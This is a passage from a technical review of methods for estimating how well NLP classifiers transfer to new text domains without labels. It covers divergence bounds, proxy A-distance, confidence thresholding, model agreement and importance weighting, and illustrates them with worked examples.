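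The value of local training text varies so much that it makes sense to test the existing model on local text first. If the score is good enough, the developers can stop there. If not, they can use the same labels for both training and testing. To do this, they can divide the labelled text into five parts, keeping all the text from one author or conversation in the same part. They then train on the old data plus four parts, test on the fifth, and rotate until each part has been used for testing. Repeating this with half as many local labels would show whether accuracy is still rising as labels are added, and so whether to pay for more.

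## Predicting transfer from the distance between two corpora

Developers who have plenty of text from a new domain but no labels can try label-free estimation, which is predicting a model's accuracy from the unlabelled text alone. The oldest approach is to measure how much the new text differs from the training text and predict a larger drop in accuracy for a larger difference.

### An upper limit on the target error

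Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave this idea a mathematical form. For a task with two classes, they proved that any classifier $h$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The left side is the classifier's error rate on the target domain. $\mathcal{H}$ is the family of classifiers that $h$ belongs to, such as all those that add up a weight for each word. The terms on the right are:

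- $\varepsilon_S(h)$, the error rate on the source domain, which developers can estimate from a matched test set
- half the divergence between the domains. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of source texts and some share of target texts, and half the divergence is the largest difference between those shares that any pair can produce
- $\lambda$, the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

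If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 0.04, the target error is at most 19%.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the best single classifier for both domains. On target text, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on target text is at most their rate on source text plus half the divergence. On source text, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

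Developers can estimate the divergence without labels, because it depends only on how often classifiers disagree with each other. Estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels, because it includes an error rate on the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible, because words of praise and blame mean much the same for books as for kitchenware.

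### The proxy A-distance

Finding the exact divergence is computationally intractable for common families of classifiers, so researchers use a substitute called the proxy A-distance:

1. They mix unlabelled texts from the two corpora and mark each one with the corpus it came from.
2. They train a classifier to tell the corpora apart and measure its error rate $e$.
3. They compute $2(1-2e)$.

If the classifier can only guess, $e$ is 50% and the distance is 0. If it is always right, the distance is 2. With $e = 5\%$, the distance is $2(1 - 0.10) = 1.8$.

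The next table shows the bound for a model with a source error of 8%, with this distance substituted for the divergence and $\lambda$ set to zero, the most favourable case.

| Error in telling the corpora apart | Proxy A-distance | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 8% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 28% |
| 25% | 1.0 | 58% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 98% |
| 0% | 2.0 | 108% |

At a distance of 1.8 the bound is useless, because it is higher than the 50% error rate of a coin flip. It would guarantee that this model beats a coin flip only if the corpora were so alike that the classifier assigned more than 29% of the texts to the wrong corpus.

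The proxy can be smaller than the divergence in the theorem, so even these limits are not guaranteed. The proxy measures how well one classifier separates the corpora, while the theorem uses disagreements between pairs of classifiers, which can differ more between domains. The trained classifier may also separate the corpora less well than the best possible one.

The full theorem adds an allowance for error in estimating the divergence from a sample. Ben-David and colleagues had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain and represented each review by 1,600 words and word pairs. With 6,000 reviews per domain, the allowance is about 9, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews per domain. The researchers found that training on more distant kinds of product led to more errors on clothing reviews, but they did not offer the bound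 as a numerical forecast.

The bound can be far above the actual error. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, reports a proxy A-distance of 1.796 between the Wall Street Journal and abstracts of biomedical papers, which means their classifier mistook the source only about 5% of the time. A part-of-speech tagger trained on just 100 Journal sentences got 25.3% of the words in the abstracts wrong. That error rate is high, but far below the roughly 90% that the bound allows.

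The researchers then compressed the tagger's three million features to 200 in two ways. Random compression cut the distance to 0.223 but raised the tagging error to 56.1%. A method that groups words by how they behave in both corpora cut the distance to 0.211 and the error to 21.6%. The distances are almost equal, but random compression also removed information the tagger needed, so the tagger fitted even its training text poorly. A small distance therefore predicts good transfer only if the error on the training text is also small.

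The proxy also depends on details unrelated to the two domains, such as the type of classifier and the length of the texts. Whole articles are easier to tell apart than single sentences from the same articles. Distances are comparable only if developers compute them the same way.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence and other measures

A simpler method compares how often each word occurs. Let $P(w)$ and $Q(w)$ be the frequencies of word $w$ in the two corpora, and let $M(w)$ be their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

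$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}.$$

The distance between two corpora is 0 if their word frequencies are identical and 1 if they have no words in common.

| Word | News, $P$ | Tweets, $Q$ | Average, $M$ | $P\log_2(P/M)$ | $Q\log_2(Q/M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| said | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.271 | −0.132 |
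| lol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.300 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.271 | 0.168 |

The divergence is half of $0.271 + 0.168$, or about 0.22. This is also the average information, in bits, that one randomly chosen word gives about which corpus it came from. The word "lol" is enough to identify the corpus, while "the" gives no information.

An even simpler measure is the unknown-word rate, the share of words in the new text that never occur in the training text. This rate was about half in the sample of tweets on which Plank's tagger scored only 67.2%.

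Researchers can also compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained language model uses to represent texts. Similar texts get similar numbers, so the distance between two corpora can reflect meaning as well as vocabulary. But the result depends heavily on which model produces the embeddings. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) used such distances to rank programs that generate text. Four distance formulas gave nearly the same ranking when they used the same embedding model, with an average rank correlation of 0.97, but switching to another embedding model changed the ranking substantially.

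### How closely distance tracks real drops

Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) surveyed the measures in use in *Domain Divergences* and tested 12 of them on 130 pairs of source and target domains. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on each source domain to tag parts of speech, find names or judge whether reviews were favourable. The table shows how closely some of the measures correlated with the source drop.

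| Measure | Tagging | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Vocabulary overlap (sign reversed) | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (compares the spread of embeddings) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine distance between embeddings | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Most of the measures were informative, and counting words worked about as well as more elaborate methods. But a correlation of 0.41 means the divergence accounts for only 17% of the variation in drops. The correlation of 0.71 for reviews corresponds to 50%, but it is based on only about 20 pairs drawn from five kinds of review. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues recommend the proxy A-distance if there is enough text to train the classifier, and Jensen-Shannon divergence as a strong and easy alternative. They call cosine distance unreliable despite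 its popularity.

They also checked whether each dataset was a distinct domain. On most measures, texts were on average slightly closer to texts in some other dataset than to others in their own. A single distance between two datasets therefore leaves out a lot of variation within each.

Distance may matter less for pretrained models. In *EnSiTa*, Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2026) built a collection of English, Sinhala and Tamil translations from domains such as health, news, film subtitles and the Bible, then trained models on one domain and tested them on others. For a model trained from scratch, Jensen-Shannon divergence correlated at −0.56 with translation quality on the other domains. The relationship was less visible for pretrained models, which had already learned from many other kinds of text. Because the correlation uses the score on each target domain rather than the drop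 in score, it also reflects how hard that domain is to translate.

For NLLB, a pretrained translation model, divergence was more useful for predicting how much fine-tuning would harm its general ability. When Ranathunga and colleagues increased the Bible training set from 1,000 to 25,000 sentence pairs, NLLB lost 7.2 points on a general test scored from 0 to 100. Adding more news text made almost no difference. Across eight domains, the rank correlation between a domain's average divergence from the others and the change in score was −0.71, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the health text, which also differed strongly from several other domains, was the best training source for NLLB. Its very small training set probably limited the damage.

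Two recent studies of detectors for machine-written text reached opposite results. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared rewrites by 23 versions of language models. The more two versions' rewrites diverged, the less often a detector trained on one version's rewrites caught the other's, with a rank correlation of −0.85 over 253 pairs. The correlation was still −0.80 after controlling for differences in date, vendor and text length. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used distances between embeddings and found that detectors tended to lose less performance on text from more distant language models. For one of its measures, the rank correlations with the loss were −0.37 and −0.32 on two collections, but neither was statistically significant.

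The choice of features may explain the disagreement. Word frequencies in rewritten scientific text probably reflect the wording each model tends to use, which helps a detector. General-purpose embeddings also represent the subject matter. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) measured distance on the ten linguistic features most useful for detection. Text domains that were close on most of these features had smaller drops in performance.

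### Turning a distance into a predicted score

A distance of 1.6 is not a prediction until developers know how large a drop usually goes with it. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, worked this out from domains that already had labels:

1. They trained a model on one domain and measured its drop on several other labelled domains.
2. They measured the distance from the training domain to each of these.
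3. They fitted a straight line to the distances and drops.
4. They measured the distance to a new domain and read the predicted drop off the line.

Suppose a model lost 4, 7 and 10 points on domains at distances of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. The line through these points is $\text{drop} = 10 \times \text{distance} - 8$. For a new domain at a distance of 1.6, it predicts a drop of 8 points, so if the model scores 90 in-domain, it should score about 82 on the new domain.

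Elsahar and Gallé tested this on 23 review domains and eight part-of-speech tagging domains. As a baseline, they predicted that the drop in every new domain would equal the average drop across the labelled domains. The table shows the prediction errors in percentage points.

| Prediction based on | Reviews, mean error | Reviews, largest error | Tagging, mean error | Tagging, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
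| Average drop | 5.20 | 12.77 | 1.06 | 1.67 |
| Proxy A-distance | 2.51 | 8.16 | 1.24 | 1.70 |
| Proxy A-distance on the model's own features | 2.15 | 4.64 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In the last row, a classifier distinguishes the domains using the task model's internal representation of each text rather than the text itself. This representation should keep mostly what matters for the task. This method gave the best predictions, and its mean error of about two points for reviews is small enough for many decisions.

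For tagging, the ordinary proxy A-distance predicted the drop slightly less accurately than a baseline that always guessed the average drop. The drops were so similar that this baseline was off by only about a point, which left little variation to predict. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with models that predict another model's errors. When the differences in accuracy between domains were artificially widened, the correlation between predicted and true rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

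The method needs no labels from the new domain, but fitting the line requires several other labelled domains. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) criticises earlier distance measures for this requirement. Elsahar and Gallé found that three labelled domains were enough for acceptable predictions. A team with three could also use their average drop as its forecast, but for reviews, using distance roughly halved the error of that forecast. The relationship between distance and drop varied with the source domain, so a line fitted to one model may not suit another.

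### Differences that do not affect the task

Two corpora can be easy to tell apart for reasons that have no effect on a model's accuracy. Elsahar and Gallé showed this by adding one tag to the start of every source review and a different tag to every target review. The tags were unrelated to whether a review was favourable, but they made the two domains trivial to separate. The proxy A-distance rose to its maximum for every pair of domains, and its predictions had the same mean error as the baseline's, 4.35 points. The version based on the model's own features did slightly worse, at 4.6, though the tags affected it less when the model had more layers. Email headers and website footers can have the same effect in real corpora.

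Whether a difference between two corpora matters also depends on the model. In the invented news corpus, the classifier that relied on datelines lost 48.5 points on the single newspaper, while the one that relied on named witnesses lost nothing. A distance computed from the texts alone is the same for both classifiers, so it can't predict the gap between their results.

The direction of transfer matters too. Jensen-Shannon divergence and the proxy A-distance between the Journal and Brown are the same in both directions. But Pradhan and colleagues' role labellers lost far more performance going from the Journal to Brown than the reverse, mostly because Brown was harder. Fitting a separate line for each source domain can account for part of this difference, but distance alone does not show how difficult the new text is.

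### Differences in labelling

Distance between texts can't measure concept shift, a change in which label is right. Suppose two companies receive the same mix of messages, and 20% are refund requests, which only the first company labels as complaints. Every distance between the two sets of messages is zero, but a classifier that is perfect for the first company is wrong on 20% of the second's messages. In the bound, this disagreement is part of $\lambda$. Any classifier must get each refund request wrong for one of the companies, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.20.

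Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues trained a name-finding model on the newswire section of OntoNotes, a large labelled collection of English text. The model had an F1 of 76 on telephone conversations from OntoNotes, but only 52 on CoNLL-2003, another collection of newswire. Someone judging by genre would have expected a lower score on the telephone conversations. CoNLL-2003 was not especially difficult, since a model trained on it scored 90. The two collections divide names into different categories, which probably accounts for much of the loss.

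## Predicting transfer from a model's outputs on unlabelled text

Several methods use a classifier's outputs on text from a new domain to estimate its accuracy there without labels. These outputs depend on the classifier as well as the text, unlike a distance between two corpora.

Suppose a company has a classifier that decides whether an incoming message is a complaint. It is right on 90% of held-out emails. The company now wants to use it on chat messages, which nobody has labelled.

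### Difference of confidences

The classifier gives each label a probability and picks the more probable one. Its confidence is the probability of the label it picks. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets 80% of messages right when its confidence is 80%. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy.

Neural networks are often overconfident, however. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, found that average confidence overestimated the accuracy of image classifiers on new kinds of picture. They proposed a correction called the difference of confidences. If $A_S$ is the accuracy on the source domain, and $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the average confidences on the source and target, the estimate is

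$$\hat{A}_T = A_S - (C_S - C_T).$$

Suppose the complaint classifier's confidence has only four possible values:

| Confidence | Share of emails | Share of chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% |
| 70% | 8% | 11% |
| 60% | 2% | 11% |
| Average confidence | 95% | 89% |

On emails, the classifier's average confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 90%, so it is overconfident by five points. Its average confidence on chat is 89%. If it is overconfident by the same five points there, its accuracy on chat should be about 84%.

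Guillory and colleagues also learned the relationship between confidence and accuracy from artificially altered pictures. This cut the prediction error on naturally different pictures by nearly half compared with other methods. When they fitted the proxy A-distance and other distances in the same way, the predictions were worse than those from plain average confidence.

But how far confidence falls depends on the kind of shift. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compared corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones, with pictures of unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, such as breeds of dog missing from the training data. When both reduced accuracy equally, confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points for the corrupted pictures but only 9.9 for the unfamiliar kinds. A developer who used corrupted pictures to learn how confidence relates to accuracy would therefore underestimate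 the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar kinds.

Calibrated confidence is also hard to transfer between datasets for language models that reason before answering. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a calibration method based on the probabilities a model gives to the tokens (words or parts of words) it writes. The method was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when moved from one mathematics dataset to another.

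### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed counting confident answers instead of averaging confidence:

1. Developers find the threshold that 90% of the held-out emails exceed, because the classifier is right on 90% of them.
2. They count the share of chat messages that exceed the same threshold and use it as the estimate of accuracy.

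In the table above, any threshold between 70% and 90% works. Such a threshold has 78% of chat messages above it, so the estimated accuracy on chat is 78%. The method only requires the number of messages below the threshold to match the number of misclassified messages, on chat as well as on emails; they needn't be the same messages. This estimate is six points lower than the one from the difference of confidences, and the unlabelled messages don't show which is closer to the true accuracy.

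Most of Garg and colleagues' tests used images, but two used text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT to predict the ratings of Amazon reviews and to recognise toxic online comments. The table shows the average error of each estimate in percentage points, after calibration on the source data.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 2.3 | 11.0 |
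| Importance weighting | 2.3 | 10.8 |
| Disagreement between two models | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 1.6 | 7.1 |

Thresholding did best on both the reviews and the comments. Its error on the reviews was 1.6 points, which is small enough for most purposes, but average confidence was almost as good. Its error on the comments was 7 points, large enough that a serious loss of accuracy could go unnoticed. Thresholding also did badly on four image datasets in which the classes were familiar but the kinds within them were not. Its average error there was between 7 and 18 points, although the other methods did worse.

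### Agreement between models

The disagreement method in the table trains two models on the same data and estimates the error rate as the share of texts on which they disagree. It fails when both models give the same wrong answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a more useful way to use agreement.

Miller and colleagues found that models' accuracies on two datasets often lie along a straight line on the probit scale. Baek and colleagues built their method on this finding. They found that when neural networks' accuracies follow such a line, the agreement between pairs of networks lies along nearly the same line. Unlike the accuracy line, the agreement line can be fitted without target labels.

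1. Developers train several networks on the emails.
2. They measure how often each pair agrees on held-out emails and on chat messages.
3. They convert these figures to probits and fit a straight line.
4. They put the classifier's accuracy on emails into the equation of the line and convert the result back to a percentage.

| Pair | Agreement on emails | Agreement on chat |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 85% | 72% |
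| A and C | 88% | 76% |
| B and C | 92% | 82% |

The line through these points has a slope of 0.90 and an intercept of −0.35. An accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28, and $0.90 \times 1.28 - 0.35$ is about 0.80, which converts back to an estimate of 79%.

A refined version also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the target. Let $G_S$ and $G_T$ be the agreement between networks $h$ and $h'$ on the source and target, and let $a$ be the slope of the line. Then

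$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(A_T(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(A_T(h'))\right] = \Phi^{-1}(G_T) + a\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(A_S(h)) + \Phi^{-1}(A_S(h'))\right] - \Phi^{-1}(G_S)\right).$$

Each pair gives one equation, and three or more networks give enough equations to solve for every network's target accuracy. On eight image datasets where accuracy and agreement followed a line, this version's average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 points. Using several copies of a single network, saved at different points in training, also worked, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets, so developers do not have to train dozens of networks.

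Developers can also check the method's main assumption without labels. The line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement on the hospital images in Camelyon17, and 42% on a set of wildlife photographs. The estimates were off by about five points on both. A developer who saw such a scattered plot would know not to rely on the estimate, whereas confidence-based methods have no equivalent check. However, the match between the two lines is an empirical finding, and the lines had different slopes and intercepts for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

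### Reweighting the source examples

Importance weighting estimates accuracy from the labelled source examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the target. If $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ are the probabilities of text $x$ in the two domains, each source example gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}.$$

Suppose 20% of emails are short, and the classifier is right on 78% of the short ones and 93% of the long ones, so its overall accuracy is 90%. If 70% of chat messages are short, each short email gets a weight of 0.70/0.20, or 3.5, and each long one 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. The weighted accuracy is $0.7 \times 78 + 0.3 \times 93$, or 82.5%.

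This estimate depends mostly on the short emails, which are a small part of the sample. With these weights, 1,000 labelled emails give about as much precision as 390 equally weighted ones. Weighting could not correct the estimate for a kind of chat message that no email resembled.

With real text, developers also have to choose which features to match, because almost every message is unique. In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) avoid estimating the full probabilities by looking for the most even set of weights that gives the source data the same averages as the target data on chosen features. They report estimates 30–70% better than those of earlier methods, but they designed the method for tables with meaningful columns, such as age and income, rather than raw text or images.

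Weighting by length works only if short chat messages are as easy to classify as short emails. More generally, the relationship between inputs and labels, $P(Y \mid X)$, must stay the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this as a common assumption of methods that estimate performance without labels.

### Factors that the weights leave out

Even if the assumption holds for everything that could affect the label, it may not hold for the features a developer can measure. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish missing information that is outside the text, such as who wrote a message, from information in the text that is lost when a model turns the words into numbers.

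Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model from OpenAI, using the MATH collection of competition problems as the source. The targets were two altered versions of the problems. One changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning needed to solve them. The researchers expected the model to have seen the original problems during training but not the altered ones.

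They used a doubly robust estimate, which combines importance weights with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The estimate is correct if either the weights or the error predictions are correct. The estimates were too optimistic for both versions, and more so for the version that required different reasoning. Both parts of the estimate used numerical representations of the problems, which apparently did not capture the change in reasoning well.

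Lin and colleagues therefore propose a bound on the worst case, which adds an allowance to the estimated loss:

$$L_{\text{worst}} = L_{\text{est}} + \rho\, C_Y C_D\, \sigma\nu.$$

Developers can calculate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from the data. In the example of short and long emails, the loss is the error rate, $\sigma$ is the typical error left after predicting mistakes from length (0.29), and $\nu$ is the root mean square of the weights (1.60). The other three quantities describe unmeasured factors. $C_Y$ is how much of the remaining error these factors would explain, $C_D$ is how much they would change the weights, and $\rho$ is how closely the two effects are related. If the product of these three quantities is 0.1, the allowance is 4.7 points, and accuracy on chat could be as low as 77.8% instead of 82.5%. If it is 0.2, accuracy could be as low as 73.1%.

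To choose a plausible product, Lin and colleagues suggest hiding some known features and measuring how much difference they make. But on the mathematics problems, they used the true answers to find the product at which the bound matched GPT-4.1's actual performance. This shows that a suitable value exists, but it doesn't show that a developer without labels would have chosen it. When they used the bound to train models on two other tasks, the best value was about 0.8 for rating emotion in sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech. At 0.8, the lower limit in the email example would be about 45%, which is worse than guessing.

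### Predicting where a classifier is wrong

An error predictor is a second model that estimates which texts a classifier will get wrong. Developers run the classifier on labelled emails, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the error predictor to predict these marks from the text. They then apply the error predictor to the chat messages. If it predicts mistakes on 1,900 of 10,000 messages, the classifier's estimated accuracy is 81%.

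Rammouz and colleagues tested whether such estimates can rank domains by accuracy, which would help developers decide where to collect labels first. They used more than 14,000 tweets from 15 American cities, labelled as offensive or not, and 3,000 Amazon reviews from each of 15 product categories, labelled as positive, neutral or negative. They built classifiers from RoBERTa, a simple linear model and two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. For each training domain, they compared the predicted ranking of the other domains with the true one. The table gives the rank correlation averaged over the 15 training domains.

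| Basis of the prediction | Tweets from cities | Amazon categories |
|---|---|---|
| Drift in meaning, measured with embeddings | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Confidence of GPT-4o-mini | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Error predictor: linear model | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Error predictor: RoBERTa | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Error predictor: GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Error predictor: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Error predictor: Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
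| Error predictor: Qwen 3 32B | 0.31 | −0.14 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the only error predictor that did well on both datasets. Gemma was the best on tweets but useless on reviews, so doing well on one task is weak evidence that a predictor will do well on another.

Rammouz and colleagues conclude that ranking works under two conditions. One is that the domains differ enough in accuracy. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across cities but only 1.5 across product categories. With 3,000 reviews per category, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the "true" ranking of categories was partly luck. Ranking nearly equal domains also matters less, because picking the wrong one lowers accuracy only slightly.

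The other condition is that the errors that the error predictor flags must match the classifier's actual errors. This is nearly the same as requiring that the predictor work. Developers can check it on the source domain, but they need labels to check it on the target.

### Identical text, different labels

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy for every kind of shift. Suppose the complaint classifier labels a message as a complaint if it contains the word "refund". Half of all emails are complaints, and "refund" appears in 85% of complaints and 5% of other emails, so the classifier is right on 90% of emails. "Refund" appears in 69% of the chat messages, which have no labels.

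The rise could have at least two explanations. Under covariate shift, the proportion of complaints is unchanged among messages with the word and among messages without it. About 69% of all messages are then complaints, and the classifier's accuracy is 92%. Under label shift, complaints have become more common, but the word appears in the same proportion of complaints as before, and in the same proportion of other messages. In that case, 80% of all messages are complaints, and accuracy is 87%.

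Here, the unlabelled messages are the same under covariate shift and label shift, so a method that predicts accuracy correctly under the first must be wrong under the second. Collecting a million more unlabelled messages wouldn't help. If the meaning of "complaint" might also have changed, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Garg and colleagues show that without restrictions on the classifier, estimating accuracy from unlabelled text is as hard as finding the best possible classifier. If developers had a method that gave the true accuracy of any classifier, they could change a classifier's prediction for one text and see whether its accuracy rose. Repeating this for every text would recover the correct labels. So unlabelled text is enough to estimate accuracy only when combined with an assumption that determines how labels depend on the text.

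### When a classifier confidently follows a shortcut

The invented news corpus with datelines shows how badly these methods can fail. The classifier that always follows the dateline was right on 98.5% of stories from the original two sources but only 50% of those from the single newspaper. Suppose its confidence is the true probability of the label in the original corpus.

| Story | Confidence | Share of original corpus | Share of newspaper |
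|---|---|---|---|
| Dateline, names witnesses | 99.7% | 39.3% | 49% |
| Dateline, no witnesses | 96.1% | 10.2% | 49% |
| No dateline, names witnesses | 92.5% | 10.7% | 1% |
| No dateline, no witnesses | 99.5% | 39.8% | 1% |
| Average confidence | | 98.5% | 97.9% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on the original corpus. Its average confidence is only 0.6 points lower on the newspaper, so the difference of confidences predicts an accuracy of 97.9%. Importance weighting gives the same figure, because it assumes that a dateline is as good a sign of truth in the newspaper as in the original corpus. Thresholding predicts at least 99%, because only the least confident 1.5% of original stories should fall below the threshold, and these all belong to the third row, which makes up 1% of the newspaper.

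Agreement between models is no better a predictor of transfer if every model relies on the dateline, since the models then agree on all stories from both sources. A model that relies on the witnesses instead agrees with the dateline model on 79% of stories in the original corpus and 50% in the newspaper. The fall shows that something has changed, but not which of the two models has become less accurate.

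These methods can work even when a model relies on a shortcut. Garg and colleagues prove that thresholding works for a simple classifier that combines a shortcut with a feature that always separates the classes, provided that only the shortcut's reliability changes. When the shortcut indicates the wrong class, the two features conflict, and the classifier makes mistakes and loses confidence at the same rate, so both rise together as conflicts become more common. The news classifier behaves differently because the dateline was so reliable in training that the classifier's confidence stays above 92% even when the two clues conflict.

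### Ten methods on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, only two of which contained text. They measured how well each method ranked different models on the same new dataset. Rammouz and colleagues instead ranked domains for one model, and a method that is good at one task may be poor at the other.

The four methods that did best overall included average thresholded confidence and agreement between models. The third checks whether a model's answer changes when a picture is slightly altered, and Yu and colleagues did not apply it to text. The fourth, COTT, compares the labels a model predicts on the target with the true labels in the source data. The table gives rank correlations between predicted and true performance for three of these four methods and for the difference of confidences.

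| Dataset | Thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Amazon reviews (text) | 0.75 | −0.23 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Toxic comments (text) | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| Hair colour | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

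Artificial corruptions, which earlier studies used most, were among the easiest shifts to predict. The last three datasets contain strong shortcuts, and the researchers tested on the group for which the shortcut fails. In the hair-colour dataset, the training photographs show mostly blond women and dark-haired men, and the test group is blond men. Models tend to label these men as not blond with high confidence, and Yu and colleagues suggest this is why the methods fail.

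A change in class balance is probably part of the explanation too. All the men in the test group are blond, so a perfect model would give every photograph the same label. COTT treats predictions that differ this much from the source labels as a sign of low accuracy, so it would rank the best models last. This may contribute more to its strong negative correlations than shortcuts do.

Yu and colleagues checked the effect of testing on a single class by using a different image dataset, which had no strong shortcuts. Five methods that don't depend on the mix of classes had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 on this dataset. This suggests that shortcuts did harm the methods based on confidence and agreement, although the datasets also differed in other ways, such as the number of classes.

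The mix of predicted classes can still be informative. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, note that a failing model may be very confident while using only a few of the available labels. They recommend the nuclear norm, a single number that is high when a model's predictions are both confident and spread across the classes. It did best in their tests, but in *ODP-Bench* its correlation was 0.08 on Amazon reviews and −0.78 on toxic comments. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such measures may work poorly when the classes are very unequal in size. If the task is to find rare complaints, for example, an accurate classifier should give most messages the same label.

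### A foundation model as a second opinion

Models trained on the same corpus may all follow the same shortcut. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, therefore bring in a foundation model, which has learned from a much larger and more varied collection of data. Their method, FRAP, works as follows:

1. Developers run both models on the unlabelled target data.
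2. They rescale the foundation model's probabilities to make them as similar as possible to those of the model under test.
3. They average the two sets of probabilities for each item, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. They score how closely the tested model's answer matches this average, by multiplying the two probabilities for each label and adding the results.
5. They choose a threshold on labelled source data so that the share of items below it equals the error rate there. The share of target items below it is the predicted error rate.

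Suppose the complaint classifier gives a message a 90% probability of being a complaint. The score is 0.75 if the foundation model gives it 70%, and 0.61 if the foundation model gives it 30%. With a threshold between those scores, the method would count the message as a likely error only in the second case, even though the classifier's confidence is the same in both.

Li and colleagues tested FRAP on 18 sets of images, using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, as the foundation model. FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for COTT and 8.5 for average thresholded confidence. It was the most accurate method on six of the 18 sets. On one set of new CIFAR-10 pictures, its error was 2.1 points, compared with 7.0 for the best competing method. But on handwritten digits its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the difference of confidences.

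A control experiment weakens the case that the second opinion explains the method's accuracy. When Li and colleagues replaced the foundation model's answers with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly lower than the error of thresholded confidence. Good second opinions improved the estimates, but even without them the method did nearly as well as some of its rivals.

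Li and colleagues leave language for future work. A large language model could fill the same role for text, but it would help only where its mistakes differ from the classifier's. If the language model also treated a dateline as a sign of truth, it would agree with the news classifier on the retracted stories, and the estimate would still be too high.

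## Whether large pretrained language models close the gap

Most of the systems described so far learned their task from labelled text of one kind. Developers pretrain large language models, by contrast, on huge collections of unlabelled text, including newspapers, novels, forum posts, product reviews and much else from the web. Users can then assign a task in a prompt, with or without worked examples.

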